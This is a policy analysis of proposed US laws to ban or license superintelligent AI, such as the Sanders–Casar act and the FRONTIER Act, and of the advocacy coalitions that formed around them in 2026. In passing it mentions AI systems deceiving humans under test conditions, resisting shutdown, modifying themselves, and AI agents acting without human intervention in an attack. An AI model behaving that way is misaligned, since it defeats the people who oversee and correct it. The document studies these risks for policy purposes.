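The sponsors changed their definition of superintelligence during September. The one-page summary from early that month, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covers systems whose capabilities "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", and any system that someone could easily modify to reach that level. The release of 23 September covers an AI that "exceeds" human performance "across most domains". *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) similarly describes the bill's text as banning systems that beat human performance in most domains or tasks.

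The most important change is the removal of "match". Roll Call distinguishes superintelligence from artificial general intelligence, a theoretical AI that could equal human reasoning. The early wording would have permanently banned both kinds of AI. Under the later wording, a company could in principle get permission to build a system as good as people at everything, as long as it was not better than them at most things. "Most" is also harder to satisfy than "a broad range", which might mean four fields out of ten.

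Suppose, for illustration, that mental work divides neatly into ten domains.

| Hypothetical system | Early September wording | 23 September wording |
|---|---|---|
| Equals people in all ten | Banned | Not banned |
| Beats people in four, trails badly in six | Arguable | Not banned |
| Beats people in six, trails in four | Very likely banned | Banned |
| Beats people in eight, but only after its developer removes a software limit | Banned, if removing the limit is easy | Depends on whether the limit counts |

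Neither version specifies which humans to compare the system with. A system can outdo a typical adult at tax law, organic chemistry and Portuguese without outdoing a tax lawyer, a chemist and a translator. In the commentary *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, software blogger Ganglani (2026) is confident that no model on the market meets the definition, because the best ones still fail at tasks a competent intern can handle. That holds if the standard is the best human in each field, but if it is an average person, a prosecutor could at least argue that some existing models meet the definition.

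A system can also count as superintelligent because of the harm it could do. The early summary covered any AI that could devise and carry out a plan to take power from humanity, for instance by "overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government". The September release adds the destruction of humanity and drops "undermining", which could have covered an AI that was very effective at propaganda. Ganglani thinks a narrow model that can design a pathogen would arguably qualify. But as Stan reports it, the bill requires that the system be able to carry out the destruction as well as plan it, so a model that could only design the pathogen would probably not qualify.

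The bill deals with weapons recipes separately, through what it calls "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call, these include the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. Crowell & Moring lists the abilities to speed up AI research, break into secured systems and keep running when a human tries to switch the system off. The firm presents its list as the definition of superintelligence, but it looks much more like part of the precursor list. Casar told reporters that the bill bans systems with these characteristics and targets recursive self-improvement, Common Dreams reported. The official section-by-section summary is milder about a system's ability to change its own functions, which, in Stan's account, it treats as a warning sign to watch for.

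Restrictions on these precursors may affect more companies than the ban itself. Many existing chatbots will deceive a person under some test conditions, so a literal ban on systems that can deceive humans would cover much of the industry. Casar says the bill would not pause all AI, so someone would have to decide how much deception to allow.

The pause would start at once and cover systems trained with at least 10^25 operations. That threshold is low enough that anyone training a competitive model would cross it in the first week. If each chip performed 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, an illustrative round number, a cluster of 100,000 chips would cross it in just under three days. Fithian estimates that GPT-6 Astra used roughly that many chips at a minimum.

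The pause would end when a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has set clear rules. A president who disliked the pause could therefore shorten it by filling the posts quickly and approving weak rules, while a Senate that refused to confirm a secretary could prolong it for years.

After the pause, companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. They would have to submit plans before development and get final approval before releasing a model to the public. The permanent rules would therefore require licenses for ordinary frontier models and ban superintelligence.

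The department, advised by a board of scientists, would monitor frontier systems from development onwards. It would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as defeating shutdown commands or carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks, and the destruction of any superintelligence built despite the ban. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* adds that it could order companies to disconnect a system from the internet, modify it or make it inoperable. Disconnecting a system is fairly simple, but removing one skill from a trained model and proving that it has gone is a research problem, so inspectors might have to settle for restrictions on the model instead.

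A company that broke the law could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk explains as legal action forcing it to dissolve and close permanently. Individuals could get up to 20 years in prison, which the sponsors compare with the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Ganglani warns that researchers could in principle go to prison, and contrasts the penalties with those in the European Union's AI Act, which caps fines at 35 million euros or 7% of worldwide turnover. The Associated Press story *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, published in the Los Angeles Times, limits the 20-year term to "some cases". Tom's Guide reports that the term applies to certain company decision-makers, and to individuals outside a company, who break the law recklessly. On that account, an ordinary engineer following instructions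 at a large laboratory would probably not be the target. The government could also seize intellectual property and other assets connected with a violation.

The bill would commit the United States to seeking international agreements against superintelligence, coordinating with allies and using export controls. The new department would work on the agreements with the State Department. The bill's domestic measures would not depend on those agreements, so in the terms of the argument between Alexander and Mowshowitz, the country would stop alone while trying to persuade others to stop too. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, object to a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement.

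### Bills built on testing and emergency powers

Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938) with Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, on 29 September 2025, almost a year before the Sanders–Casar bill. PolicyRisk, a bill-tracking site, lists Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, as a cosponsor from March 2026. The bill would have the Department of Energy run a testing programme for models trained with computation above a threshold, which CongressDocket gives as 10^26 operations. That is ten times the Sanders–Casar threshold, but the imaginary cluster would still exceed it in about 29 days.

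Developers would have to take part and hand over materials such as code, training data and model weights, according to LegisTrack's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. The duty would apply to anyone who designs, builds, owns or substantially modifies an advanced system, or who starts a training run for one. The department would run standard and classified tests and try at least as hard as real attackers to break a model's safeguards. A company that did not comply could not deploy its model, either as a product or an open-source release, and would face a fine of at least $1 million for each day of violation, as Legisletter's *S. 2938* explains.

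An Economist article in the Hindustan Times calls this the toughest of the bills. It is much stricter about making companies submit to tests than about the results. To deploy a model, a developer must comply with the programme, but the model doesn't have to pass. A company that handed over everything, took every test and received a terrible report would apparently have met its obligation. It would then be up to Congress to act on the report.

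The bill would also have the government assess superintelligence, whereas Sanders and Casar would prohibit it. Its definition of superintelligence starts with AI that can operate autonomously for long periods. The testing programme would study how near such systems are and prepare options for containing and overseeing them. If superintelligence looked likely, those options could include nationalisation, or government control of the technology. The department would have 360 days to send Congress a plan. Nationalisation is more drastic than anything else in the regulation camp's bills, but the bill would only let the department propose it to lawmakers, not authorise it.

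Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House in June 2026, and by mid-November it had 11 cosponsors from both parties. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring, the bill would require incident reports, independent audits and continuing safety assessments. The Secretary of Commerce could also issue an "emergency order" to suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". Covering internal use matters because a company can do a great deal with a model before selling it.

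The Economist article describes a House bill with this emergency power, evidently the FRONTIER Act, that defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or at least $1 billion in damage. As with any numerical threshold, some serious harms would fall just short, such as a cyberattack that killed 40 people and caused $900 million in damage. A slow harm could pass the threshold and still not be "imminent".

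Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would require less. The companies it covers would have to "[m]aintain a technical capability" to shut down their AI systems, and the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown when a system causes certain catastrophic incidents. This capability is useful for stopping damage that has begun, since nobody can shut down a runaway system if its owners never built a way to do so. But the bill would not keep a dangerous model from being trained or sold.

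Khanna plans his own bill, the Human Control Over AI Act. According to Crowell & Moring, which relies on news reports, it would prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement until federal safeguards are in place. It would also make releasing a model that destroys civilian populations a crime against humanity, and create criminal penalties for employees who deploy unauthorised systems or disable safeguards. Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic senator-elect from Michigan, calls in his framework for banning both recursive self-improvement and superintelligence.

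Democrats have also proposed an AI Safety Board that would have 45 days of access to a model before its release. That would give outsiders time to find problems, but this helps only if the board can act on them.

In the Senate, Republican leader John Thune, Ted Cruz of Texas and Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar spent the autumn negotiating a separate bill. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters report of its terms, which two Senate aides and other people close to the talks described before any text was public. Developers of the most advanced models would owe a duty of care, requiring them to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and the draft would override state AI laws.

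Reports differ on how the government would block a model. According to Reuters, the government would block it directly, and the company could then challenge the decision in federal court. A model judged unsafe would presumably stay off the market during the case. According to the Economist, the government would first have to get a court order to keep the model off the market. Reuters also reported that the negotiators had not settled how much power the government should get.

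### The bills compared

| Bill | Trigger | Who decides | Before or after training | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Superintelligence, precursor abilities, or 10^25 operations | New Department of Artificial Intelligence | Before training and again before release | Up to 20 years in prison, dissolution, forfeiture |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | More than 10^26 operations | Energy Department tests; Congress decides what follows | From the start of training; a bar on release for companies that don't comply | At least $1 million a day |
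| FRONTIER Act | Frontier development; imminent catastrophic risk for an emergency order | Secretary of Commerce | Either | Suspension or restriction |
| AI Kill Switch Act | A catastrophic incident | Secretary of Homeland Security | After training, once harm has occurred | Shutdown order |
| Human Control Over AI Act (planned) | Capability for recursive self-improvement | Not yet settled | Until federal safeguards exist | Criminal penalties, including for employees |
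| AI Safety Board bill | Planned release | AI Safety Board | After training, 45 days before release | A wait before release |
| Senate negotiators' draft | Most advanced capabilities; a finding that a model is unsafe | Government, with a role for the courts | Duty of care at the design stage; blocking before release | Blocked release |

### One unreleased model under each bill

A hypothetical company has just trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations. The model is better than the company's researchers at designing and running AI experiments, but unremarkable at law, medicine or managing people. The company has hurt nobody and has no plans to sell the model. It is using thousands of copies to develop the next model, while a few employees choose which experiments to run.

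The model is not superintelligent under either of the Sanders–Casar definitions, because it excels in only one field. Two other parts of their bill would still stop the work. The model is far above 10^25 operations, so the pause would bar the company from developing it further or training a successor of similar size. The precursor list also includes the ability to speed up AI research, so the department could order the company to remove that ability or disable the model. But in the law's first months the department would barely exist, and nobody could tell the company what counted as removal. Because a violation could bring a 20-year sentence, the company's lawyers would probably advise switching the model off.

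Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, the company would give the Energy Department the model's code, data and weights, and government testers would examine it. They might well report that it brings superintelligence closer. But running a model inside the company that made it probably doesn't count as deployment, so copies of the model could keep working on its successor while the testers wrote their report. Ignoring the programme would cost at least $365 million a year, which a rich company could choose to pay.

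The FRONTIER Act lets the Secretary of Commerce restrict internal use, so it could apply directly to this model. Auditors would assess the model, and the company would have to report any incident. But the Secretary could stop the work only after finding an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A model that only does research does not obviously present such a risk. The danger is in what a model two generations later might do, and each step in that argument makes it harder to defend in court the claim that the risk is "imminent".

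The AI Kill Switch Act would require the company to be able to shut the model down. The Act would do nothing more unless the model caused a catastrophe.

Under Khanna's plan, the case would depend on whether the model is capable of recursive self-improvement. The company would say that humans are in charge because employees still pick the experiments. An official could reply that the model does nearly all the work of producing its successor. If the official won the argument, the model would be illegal until the safeguards were ready, and employees who deployed it anyway could be prosecuted. The self-improvement test is hard to draft because, as Ganglani's examples show, an automated search for better training settings and a coding agent that writes and runs its own tests are both weak forms of self-improvement.

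The AI Safety Board's 45 days would never begin, because the company is not planning a release. The Senate draft would require the company to design the model with catastrophe in mind, but the power to block is likewise tied to releases. Much of the regulation camp's agenda would therefore let the model keep working, even though research automation alarms both camps more than anything else. The same gap has already appeared in California's incident-reporting law. According to the Economist article, the law did not apply to the Hugging Face attack because OpenAI's agents were in an "evaluation phase" at the time.

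If the company found a way to get the same skill from only 5 × 10^24 operations, the Sanders–Casar pause and the Hawley–Blumenthal testing programme would no longer apply. The precursor list and Khanna's prohibition would still cover the model, because they depend on what a model can do.

### The problem of drafting a ban

A ban on superintelligence has to define it before it exists. Ganglani points out that too broad a definition would outlaw ordinary frontier research, while too narrow a one would not apply to anything until it was too late. He objects to jailing researchers for "building something nobody can yet define".

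The objection has some force, because nobody knows exactly what a training run will produce. A company that expects a somewhat better chatbot could instead build a system that beats people in most fields, and it would then have developed superintelligence and broken the ban. According to Tom's Guide, whether anyone goes to prison would depend on recklessness, so a court would have to decide whether the managers ignored a risk they should have taken seriously. Courts are used to deciding such questions, but the standard is much less useful to an engineer who needs to know before a training run whether it is legal.

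A company can calculate a model's training compute in advance, and an inspector can estimate it from the chips used and how long they ran. But compute is only a proxy for danger, and it becomes less accurate as training methods improve. If better methods halved the compute needed for a given ability every year, a system that takes 10^25 operations today would take 2.5 × 10^24 in two years, well below the threshold. Congress or the department would have to keep lowering the threshold, and each cut would bring more companies under the law, including many whose models posed no special danger.

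Sanders and Casar use all three kinds of line: a definition of superintelligence, a list of precursor abilities and a compute threshold. The threshold covers large projects before training, and the list covers dangerous abilities that appear in smaller ones. This is a sensible way to ban something that does not exist. But the new department would make most of the hard decisions, and in practice set the limits of the ban, because it would approve plans, interpret the precursor list and decide when a system had gone too far.

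### The problem of drafting a testing regime

Tests protect people only if someone can then refuse a release, and the regulation camp's bills are vaguest on this point. Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, testers write reports. Under the Senate draft, either an official or a judge could refuse a release; accounts differ on which. Stan reports that the negotiators were also fighting over who would run the tests. Klobuchar insisted that developers must work with government experts to verify and test their models.

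The person who refuses also needs a standard. The Office of Rep. Obernolte's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* includes "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" among the terms the act would define. This proposal is separate from and broader than the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte also sponsors. Engineers have spent decades working out acceptable levels of risk for bridges and aircraft, with many failures to learn from, but no comparable record exists for a system that might help someone make a virus.

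When the evidence about a model's danger is unclear, the two bills could lead to opposite results because they place the burden of proof on different parties. Suppose evaluators estimate a one-in-ten chance that a new model would help somebody kill more than 50 people, and officials can't decide whether to allow it. The Sanders–Casar bill would keep the model off the market because the company needs the department's approval. Under the FRONTIER Act, the model would stay in use unless the Secretary of Commerce acted.

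An official may also not want to refuse. Trump has called AI's supposed risks to humanity a "hoax", and the secretaries of Commerce, Homeland Security and Energy all work for him, as would the head of the new department. A rule that requires approval is somewhat more effective under an unwilling administration, because a model stays unreleased if officials do nothing, but such an administration could approve every model. Involving the courts, as the Senate draft does, doesn't solve the problem, because a judge can rule only on a case that the government or a company brings.

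Brad Carson of Public First Action told the Economist that supporters of federal regulation may have to compromise on how easily the government can shut down an errant model. The power to shut down models is what makes testing them worthwhile, and such a compromise could remove most of that power while leaving a bill's audits, incident reports and evaluators in place.

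## Who joins which coalition

The Alliance for Secure AI has signed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), whose principles include a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. However, the Alliance did not support the bill Sanders and Casar introduced to prohibit superintelligence. Its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, said the sponsors "deserve credit" but that "a more measured approach is necessary", Roll Call reported.

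The two positions are compatible. People who sign a principle don't have to agree on when a prohibition ends, who enforces it or who goes to prison for breaking it. A bill has to specify all three, and each choice can drive away someone who supported the principle. Letters, protests and lawsuits require more agreement than a principle but less than a bill, and the groups tried all three in the autumn of 2026.

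### From the Declaration to the bill

The Future of Life Institute published the Declaration on 4 March 2026. Unions, churches, conservative media figures, progressive campaigners and AI researchers had drafted its 33 principles in workshops and ratified them in New Orleans, according to *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026). The signers want off-switches on powerful systems, legal liability for developers, labels on AI-generated content, and tests of whether chatbots make users suicidal. They oppose legal personhood for AI. The principle on superintelligence repeats the Institute's 2025 statement almost word for word.

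The American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders and the Institute for Family Studies signed, as did ControlAI, PauseAI and Encode. Bannon, Susan Rice, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck and the consumer advocate Ralph Nader also signed. Signing takes very little effort, and the hundreds of organisations on the list include a river club and a sports-photography website. Scripps News reported that more than a million people had signed by mid-September.

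Much of this breadth comes from what the text leaves open. For example, the signers agree that people should share the economic benefits of AI broadly. In June, Sanders proposed doing this through a public wealth fund financed by a one-time tax on the stock of the largest AI companies, as the Associated Press noted in the Los Angeles Times. A conservative can endorse the principle and still vote against the tax. The Project Liberty Institute signed "in strong support" but added that the provisions on liability and competition would need more work before they could become policy.

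The word "until" similarly lets people who disagree about superintelligence support the same prohibition for now. In the Institute's 2025 poll, 64% of Americans backed a prohibition, according to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*. That included 30% who thought nobody should ever develop superhuman AI and 34% who would allow it once someone had confirmed that it was safe and controllable. The two groups would split as soon as a scientist claimed to have confirmed this.

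Support also shrinks somewhat as principles become more specific. In a March 2026 poll of 1,004 likely voters, 83% agreed that humanity must remain in control of AI, and 69% wanted to prohibit superintelligence until someone proves it safe. The 69% is still a large majority, but it is easier to support a prohibition than 20-year sentences and a new cabinet department.

The Sanders–Casar bill started with a much shorter list of supporters. The sponsors named no organisations in their press release, as reprinted in the Orlando Advocate. The supporters who spoke to the press were mostly individual employees of AI companies and other experts. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said superintelligence might turn out very well or very badly, and that people should not gamble on it. Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind, said catastrophe was the most likely outcome on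 the present course and that a ban would be a positive change.

At least one large campaign group did take up the bill. In its petition *Congress*, the environmental organisation Food & Water Watch asks legislators to sponsor and pass it. Senator Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts backed a pause on advanced AI on 16 September, according to *Hit the brakes* (Stan, 2026), but that was a week before the bill existed, and supporting a pause does not necessarily mean supporting this bill.

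### Four joint actions

Nearly 300 people attended the Future of Life Institute's Pro-Human Assembly in a Washington ballroom on 15 September, according to WKAR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026). Sanders and Bannon spoke one after the other. The day before, Curi (2026) had announced in *Scoop* that Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned as a researcher at Anthropic, would join them. The actors Ashley Judd and Joseph Gordon-Levitt also came, as did clergy of several faiths and parents whose children had died by suicide after talking to chatbots. The Declaration was already six months old, although Scripps News credits the Assembly with producing it. The event gave its supporters a public platform in Washington but didn't commit any of them to a particular law.

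The next day, 20 organisations and five individuals wrote to the Senate leaders, John Thune and Chuck Schumer. In the text posted by Americans for Responsible Innovation, or ARI (2026), the signers make three requests of any federal framework:

1. The government, and not the companies, must have the power to set binding safety standards for advanced AI.
2. Independent evaluators must audit the models, and companies must not be able to opt out.
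3. Federal rules must be a floor, leaving states free to go further.

The signers call these requests "the minimum threshold". They do not mention a ban or a pause. The third request concerned state AI laws, which more than 130 groups had already signed a letter about in June.

Irreplaceable called on its supporters to walk out on 20 October. *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists 18 partners, uses the slogan "Freeze AI Now" and compares the campaign with the movement for a nuclear freeze, which brought a million people to Central Park in 1982. On the page, Irreplaceable quotes AI researchers who fear human extinction, then accuses the companies of stealing people's work, destroying jobs, damaging the climate and spying on communities. The slogan does not specify which systems would be frozen or who would have to act, so groups can support it, as they would a general principle, without agreeing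 on those details. But joining a walkout takes more commitment than signing a statement, and nearly all the partners are groups that already organise protests on the left.

In November four groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceXSI in San Francisco Superior Court. They asked the court to stop the companies from developing and releasing new models until guardrails are in place, Common Dreams reported. Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey, filed the complaint for them. He argues that the companies are causing a public nuisance. In law, that means unreasonably interfering with a right the whole public shares, for example by polluting a river.

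Much of the plaintiffs' evidence comes from the companies' own executives and employees, who have warned of cyberattacks, bioweapons and the death of everyone on Earth. The complaint also cites recent incidents in which AI agents acted without human intervention. The warnings are awkward for the defendants, who must either stand by them or play them down. Citing them in a lawsuit could also make executives less willing to speak frankly about danger. The plaintiffs still have to persuade a judge to halt the main work of five companies over a disaster that hasn't happened, and they may well fail.

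The table covers every organisation in the letter, the walkout or the lawsuit, plus three prohibition groups that took part in none of them as organisations. Related legal entities, such as Irreplaceable and its education fund, share a row. "Staff" means someone who works there signed as an individual.

| Organisation | Declaration | Senate letter | Walkout | Lawsuit | Sanders–Casar bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
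| Public Citizen | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |
| Alliance for Secure AI | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | Declined to endorse |
| Humans in Control | Staff | Yes | Yes | – | – |
| Irreplaceable | – | – | Organiser | Yes | – |
| Heat Initiative | Yes | – | – | Yes | – |
| Evitable | Yes | – | Yes | – | – |
| Food & Water Watch | – | – | Yes | – | Petitions for it |
| Future of Life Institute, Encode, Institute for Family Studies, Common Cause, Design It For Us, Tech Oversight Project | Yes | Yes | – | – | – |
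| Demand Progress, Economic Security Project | Yes | Yes | – | – | – |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation, Center for AI Safety and its Action Fund | Staff | Yes | – | – | – |
| CommonDefense.us, Common Sense Media, Consumer Reports, FAR.AI, Issue One, Public Knowledge, Secure AI Project | – | Yes | – | – | – |
| Everyday People, Make the Road States, Gen-Z for Change, Women's March, Popular Democracy in Action, Blue Future, 18 Million Rising, Sunrise Movement, Schools Drop ICE, Voters of Tomorrow, Stop the AI Race, UltraViolet, Climate Defenders, National Nurses United | – | – | Yes | – | – |
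| ControlAI | Yes | – | – | – | Has its own draft |
| PauseAI | Yes | – | – | – | – |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute | Staff | Staff | – | – | – |

A dash in the last column does not mean opposition, since a group could have backed the bill without anyone reporting it.

Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, is the only organisation that took part in all four actions. Excluding the Declaration, which is very easy to sign, 38 organisations took part in at least one of the other three actions, but only four took part in more than one. Besides Public Citizen, these were Humans in Control, which joined the letter and the walkout; the Alliance, which joined the letter and the lawsuit; and Irreplaceable, which organised the walkout and joined the lawsuit.

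There were two coalitions that autumn, and very few organisations joined both. The letter drew policy groups and consumer advocates, including the conservative Institute for Family Studies. The walkout drew youth, climate, feminist and immigrant groups and a nurses' union, and none of its partners is obviously conservative. Most conservative groups would have found it hard to take part alongside a partner called Schools Drop ICE, a reference to the federal immigration agency.

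The lawsuit brought members of the two coalitions together, perhaps because plaintiffs need to agree on so little. The Alliance found the Sanders–Casar bill insufficiently measured, yet two months later it asked a court to stop five companies from developing new models. It may have objected to the bill's permanent ban, prison terms or new department, none of which are part of the lawsuit. Steinhauser did not say in his September statement which part he objected to. Lawyers often ask a court for more than they expect to get, so joining the suit may reveal less about the Alliance's preferred policy than endorsing a bill would.

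### Who did not sign the Senate letter

ControlAI, PauseAI and Evitable did not sign the letter. David Krueger, the researcher who wants an indefinite international moratorium, runs Evitable. MIRI did not sign as an organisation either, but Malo Bourgon of MIRI signed under his own name.

Their reasons are not documented, and it isn't clear whether anyone asked them. ControlAI's refusal to support policies that don't address extinction may not be the explanation, because the letter's signers told senators that advanced AI presents "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity". ControlAI may have thought the remedy too weak for the danger. Miotti argues in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that merely slowing down would do nothing about the threat, and he would probably take the same view of audits. That is a guess, since he does not discuss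 the letter.

He mentions the Sanders–Casar plan as a sign of momentum towards a ban. But ControlAI has given congressional offices of both parties its own draft, which would prohibit superintelligence and let other AI development continue, including for defence. The Sanders–Casar pause would cover far more, so people who agree on banning superintelligence can still disagree about a bill to do it.

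Some of the prohibition camp signed the letter, so the absences don't amount to a boycott. The Future of Life Institute signed after organising the campaign for a prohibition. Bourgon's signature is stronger evidence, because his institute wants a freeze and he was still willing to ask for audits in the meantime. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, which puts a temporary domestic pause first among its options, also signed. The other individual signatories were Alex Bores, a New York state assemblyman, Girish Sastry of Guidelight and the AI researcher Alexander Turner.

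### Sanders, Bannon and China

Sanders and Bannon both blame tech leaders. At the Assembly, Sanders complained that the public has had almost no say in AI and that executives make the decisions for profit. Bannon said tech leaders have money and power but not the public's trust. "We're not doomers," he told the audience, "but we aren't gonna give these guys carte blanche." Both men called for urgent legislation to slow AI, according to the Economist article in the Hindustan Times.

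Sanders and Bannon want nearly opposite things from China. Sanders hoped that Trump and Xi would negotiate a treaty to pause advanced AI when they met at the White House the following week. He compared this with Ronald Reagan, an "arch-conservative", working out a nuclear treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev. Bannon wanted to restrict any exchange of chips, technology or knowledge with China and to send Chinese nationals home from American laboratories.

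The two policies overlap a little. Sanders's bill lists export controls among the ways to prevent superintelligence abroad, and a government can restrict chip sales while it negotiates. But a treaty needs verification, and the schemes for it involve American and Chinese inspectors working inside each other's companies. Sanders would have to let Chinese officials into the American companies from which Bannon wants to remove Chinese researchers. Losing those researchers would probably slow the American companies, but it would not restrain anyone in China.

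The Declaration does not mention China, which must have made it easier for both wings to support. Opponents of regulation have noticed the omission. Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, told CNN that a moratorium was impossible because China would overtake the United States, and that hasty rules would make it lose the race. Anthony Aguirre, by then the Future of Life Institute's president and chief executive, replies that "nobody benefits", including the Chinese, from an out-of-control AI system. This is a good argument for seeking an agreement on superintelligence, but it doesn't help a senator decide whether to allow chip sales to China.

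The disagreement does not follow party lines exactly. Steinhauser is a conservative, but on this question he is closer to Sanders than to Bannon. On 2 September he called for Trump and Xi to reach an "enforceable, verifiable" deal that would "end the reckless competition". Ro Khanna, a Democrat, wanted an agreement on basic inspections and safety standards.

### Narrow bills and broad bills

Brad Carson thinks supporters of federal rules may have to compromise on two things to win votes from both parties. One is the power to shut down models. The other, he told the Economist, is whether a bill should cover only existential risks, such as AI that can help create biological weapons, or also matters such as liability and children's use of chatbots.

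A narrow bill gives people fewer reasons to object, so a senator who dislikes lawsuits against business might still vote for tests on whether a model can help make a virus. Covering more issues gives more people a reason to care about the bill. Few voters have ever worried about a rogue model, but many have a child who uses a chatbot or pay more for electricity than they used to.

Adding parts to a bill can lose votes or gain them. Suppose a hypothetical bill has five parts, on catastrophic risk, children, jobs, liability and data centres, and 90 of the 100 senators could accept any one of them. If their objections are unrelated and a single objection is enough to lose a vote, only about 59 senators will accept all five parts (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.59). Most Senate bills need 60, so Carson would have reason to worry about length even when every part is popular. But if the same ten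 senators object to every part, the bill keeps 90 votes. Some senators will also accept a part they dislike in exchange for one they want, so a longer bill can gain votes.

The groups took different approaches in the autumn. The signers of the September letter asked only for rules on frontier AI, and mentioned whistleblower protection and safer chatbots for children as other measures that "deserve Congress's attention". Common Sense Media, which campaigns on children and technology, signed anyway. Irreplaceable took the broad approach with its walkout. In the lawsuit, Brooke Istook of the Heat Initiative, a child-safety group, treated two dangers as products of the same negligence. She argued that chatbots have already pushed children towards suicide, and that companies with this record are now building systems they may be unable to control.

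The risk of the broad approach is that Congress can settle the easiest of a movement's many grievances and claim to have acted on AI. Data centres are an example. In a poll by the Associated Press and NORC, 53% of Americans were extremely or very concerned about AI's effect on the environment, up from 41% a year earlier. Much of the increase came from Democrats. House leaders responded to public anxiety about AI by scheduling a vote on the Ratepayer Protection Act. The bill aims to protect households from higher energy costs caused by data centres, but it would not make frontier models safer.

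### The conservative campaign

Steinhauser and his wife, Randan, are trying to bring Republicans, parents and churches into the coalition. He helped build the Tea Party movement, managed a Senate campaign for John Cornyn of Texas and helped elect Ted Cruz, who is now one of the three senators negotiating an AI bill. She has worked on campaigns in more than 30 states and leads the Alliance's Faith Coalition. They told Liron Shapira on his programme *Doom Debates* that the Alliance combines lobbying, publicity, grassroots organising and coalition-building. Steinhauser said its biggest problem was finding the capacity to use everyone who wanted to help.

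Conservatives can accept their case without accepting every argument about superintelligence. Randan Steinhauser starts from the belief that God created humans in his image, and asks whether Christians therefore have "a moral obligation to stand up and fight for humanity". Her husband relies more on distrust of the technology companies. He told Shapira that no amount of the industry's money is likely to change public opinion much, because people have heard that AI will take their jobs and might wipe out humanity. He also said "MAGA voters support safeguards".

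Shapira doubts that incremental bills move fast enough, and has the same doubt about protests against data centres, which the Steinhausers also defend as coalition-building. No law gets through Congress without supporters, and a parent who first calls a senator about chatbots may call again about superintelligence. But the next president will not take office until January 2029. If Trump keeps refusing and Coxon is right that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, a coalition ready for the next president would have a year or two at most. Someone who expects superintelligence in the 2040s has much more time for the Steinhausers' approach.

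Partisanship could also undo their work. Shapira said he had recently declared himself a Republican, partly because AI safety was becoming so tied to Democrats fighting Trump. Steinhauser thought the movement could avoid this, and pointed to Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida and Senator Josh Hawley. He conceded that Democrats had been quicker to see the politics of the issue. In September, the Democratic leaders in both chambers wanted urgent action, while Johnson thought AI companies should "self-police". Carson predicts that every Democratic presidential candidate in 2028 will support "a pause of some kind". If he is right, the prohibition camp will gain powerful allies, but people like Steinhauser may find it harder to persuade Republicans that a pause isn't a Democratic cause.

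### The older quarrel over present harms

Two years earlier, the main division among critics of the industry was between "doomers", who feared extinction, and "ethicists", who worried about surveillance, badly treated data workers and other harms that AI was already causing. *AI Regulation's Champions Can Seize Common Ground—or Be Swept Aside* (Arnold and Toner, 2024) described a feud in which ethicists dismissed talk of extinction as hype, or as a trick by companies to distract from the damage they were doing, while many doomers thought present harms trivial by comparison. Arnold and Toner argued that the quarrel helped industry lobbyists, who were happy to oppose both groups.

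They proposed policies that each side could support for its own reasons: more AI expertise in government, better ways to measure what AI systems can do, independent audits, public tracking of incidents, disclosure by developers, and clear rules on liability. An auditor who can check a model for bias can, in principle, also check whether it would help someone make a bioweapon.

Some advocacy groups outside AI safety now cite existential risk. In the September letter, Consumer Reports, Common Cause and Public Citizen joined the Center for AI Safety Action Fund in asking for mandatory independent audits, and told senators that the risks were plausibly existential. Food & Water Watch opens its petition for the Sanders–Casar bill with scientists' estimates that AI has a more than 10% chance of wiping out humanity. In 2024, an environmental group would more likely have campaigned on AI's use of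 water and electricity. Food & Water Watch's leaders may believe the estimate or just find it useful, but they no longer treat extinction as a distraction.

The reconciliation is far from complete. Three of the best-known critics of present harms, the AI Now Institute, the Algorithmic Justice League and the Distributed AI Research Institute, are not among the organisations on any of the four lists. The Declaration covers children, families, jobs and privacy but not racial discrimination, the environment or the treatment of data workers. Leaving those issues out probably made it easier for conservatives to sign, but they were much of what the ethicists were fighting about. Irreplaceable did include the climate in its walkout, which had no obvious conservative partner.

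Liability may cause the most trouble. Arnold and Toner thought it could unite doomers and ethicists, since both want developers to pay for the damage they cause, and the Declaration's signers agreed. But Carson thinks liability is one of the subjects supporters may have to leave out of a federal bill to win Republican votes.

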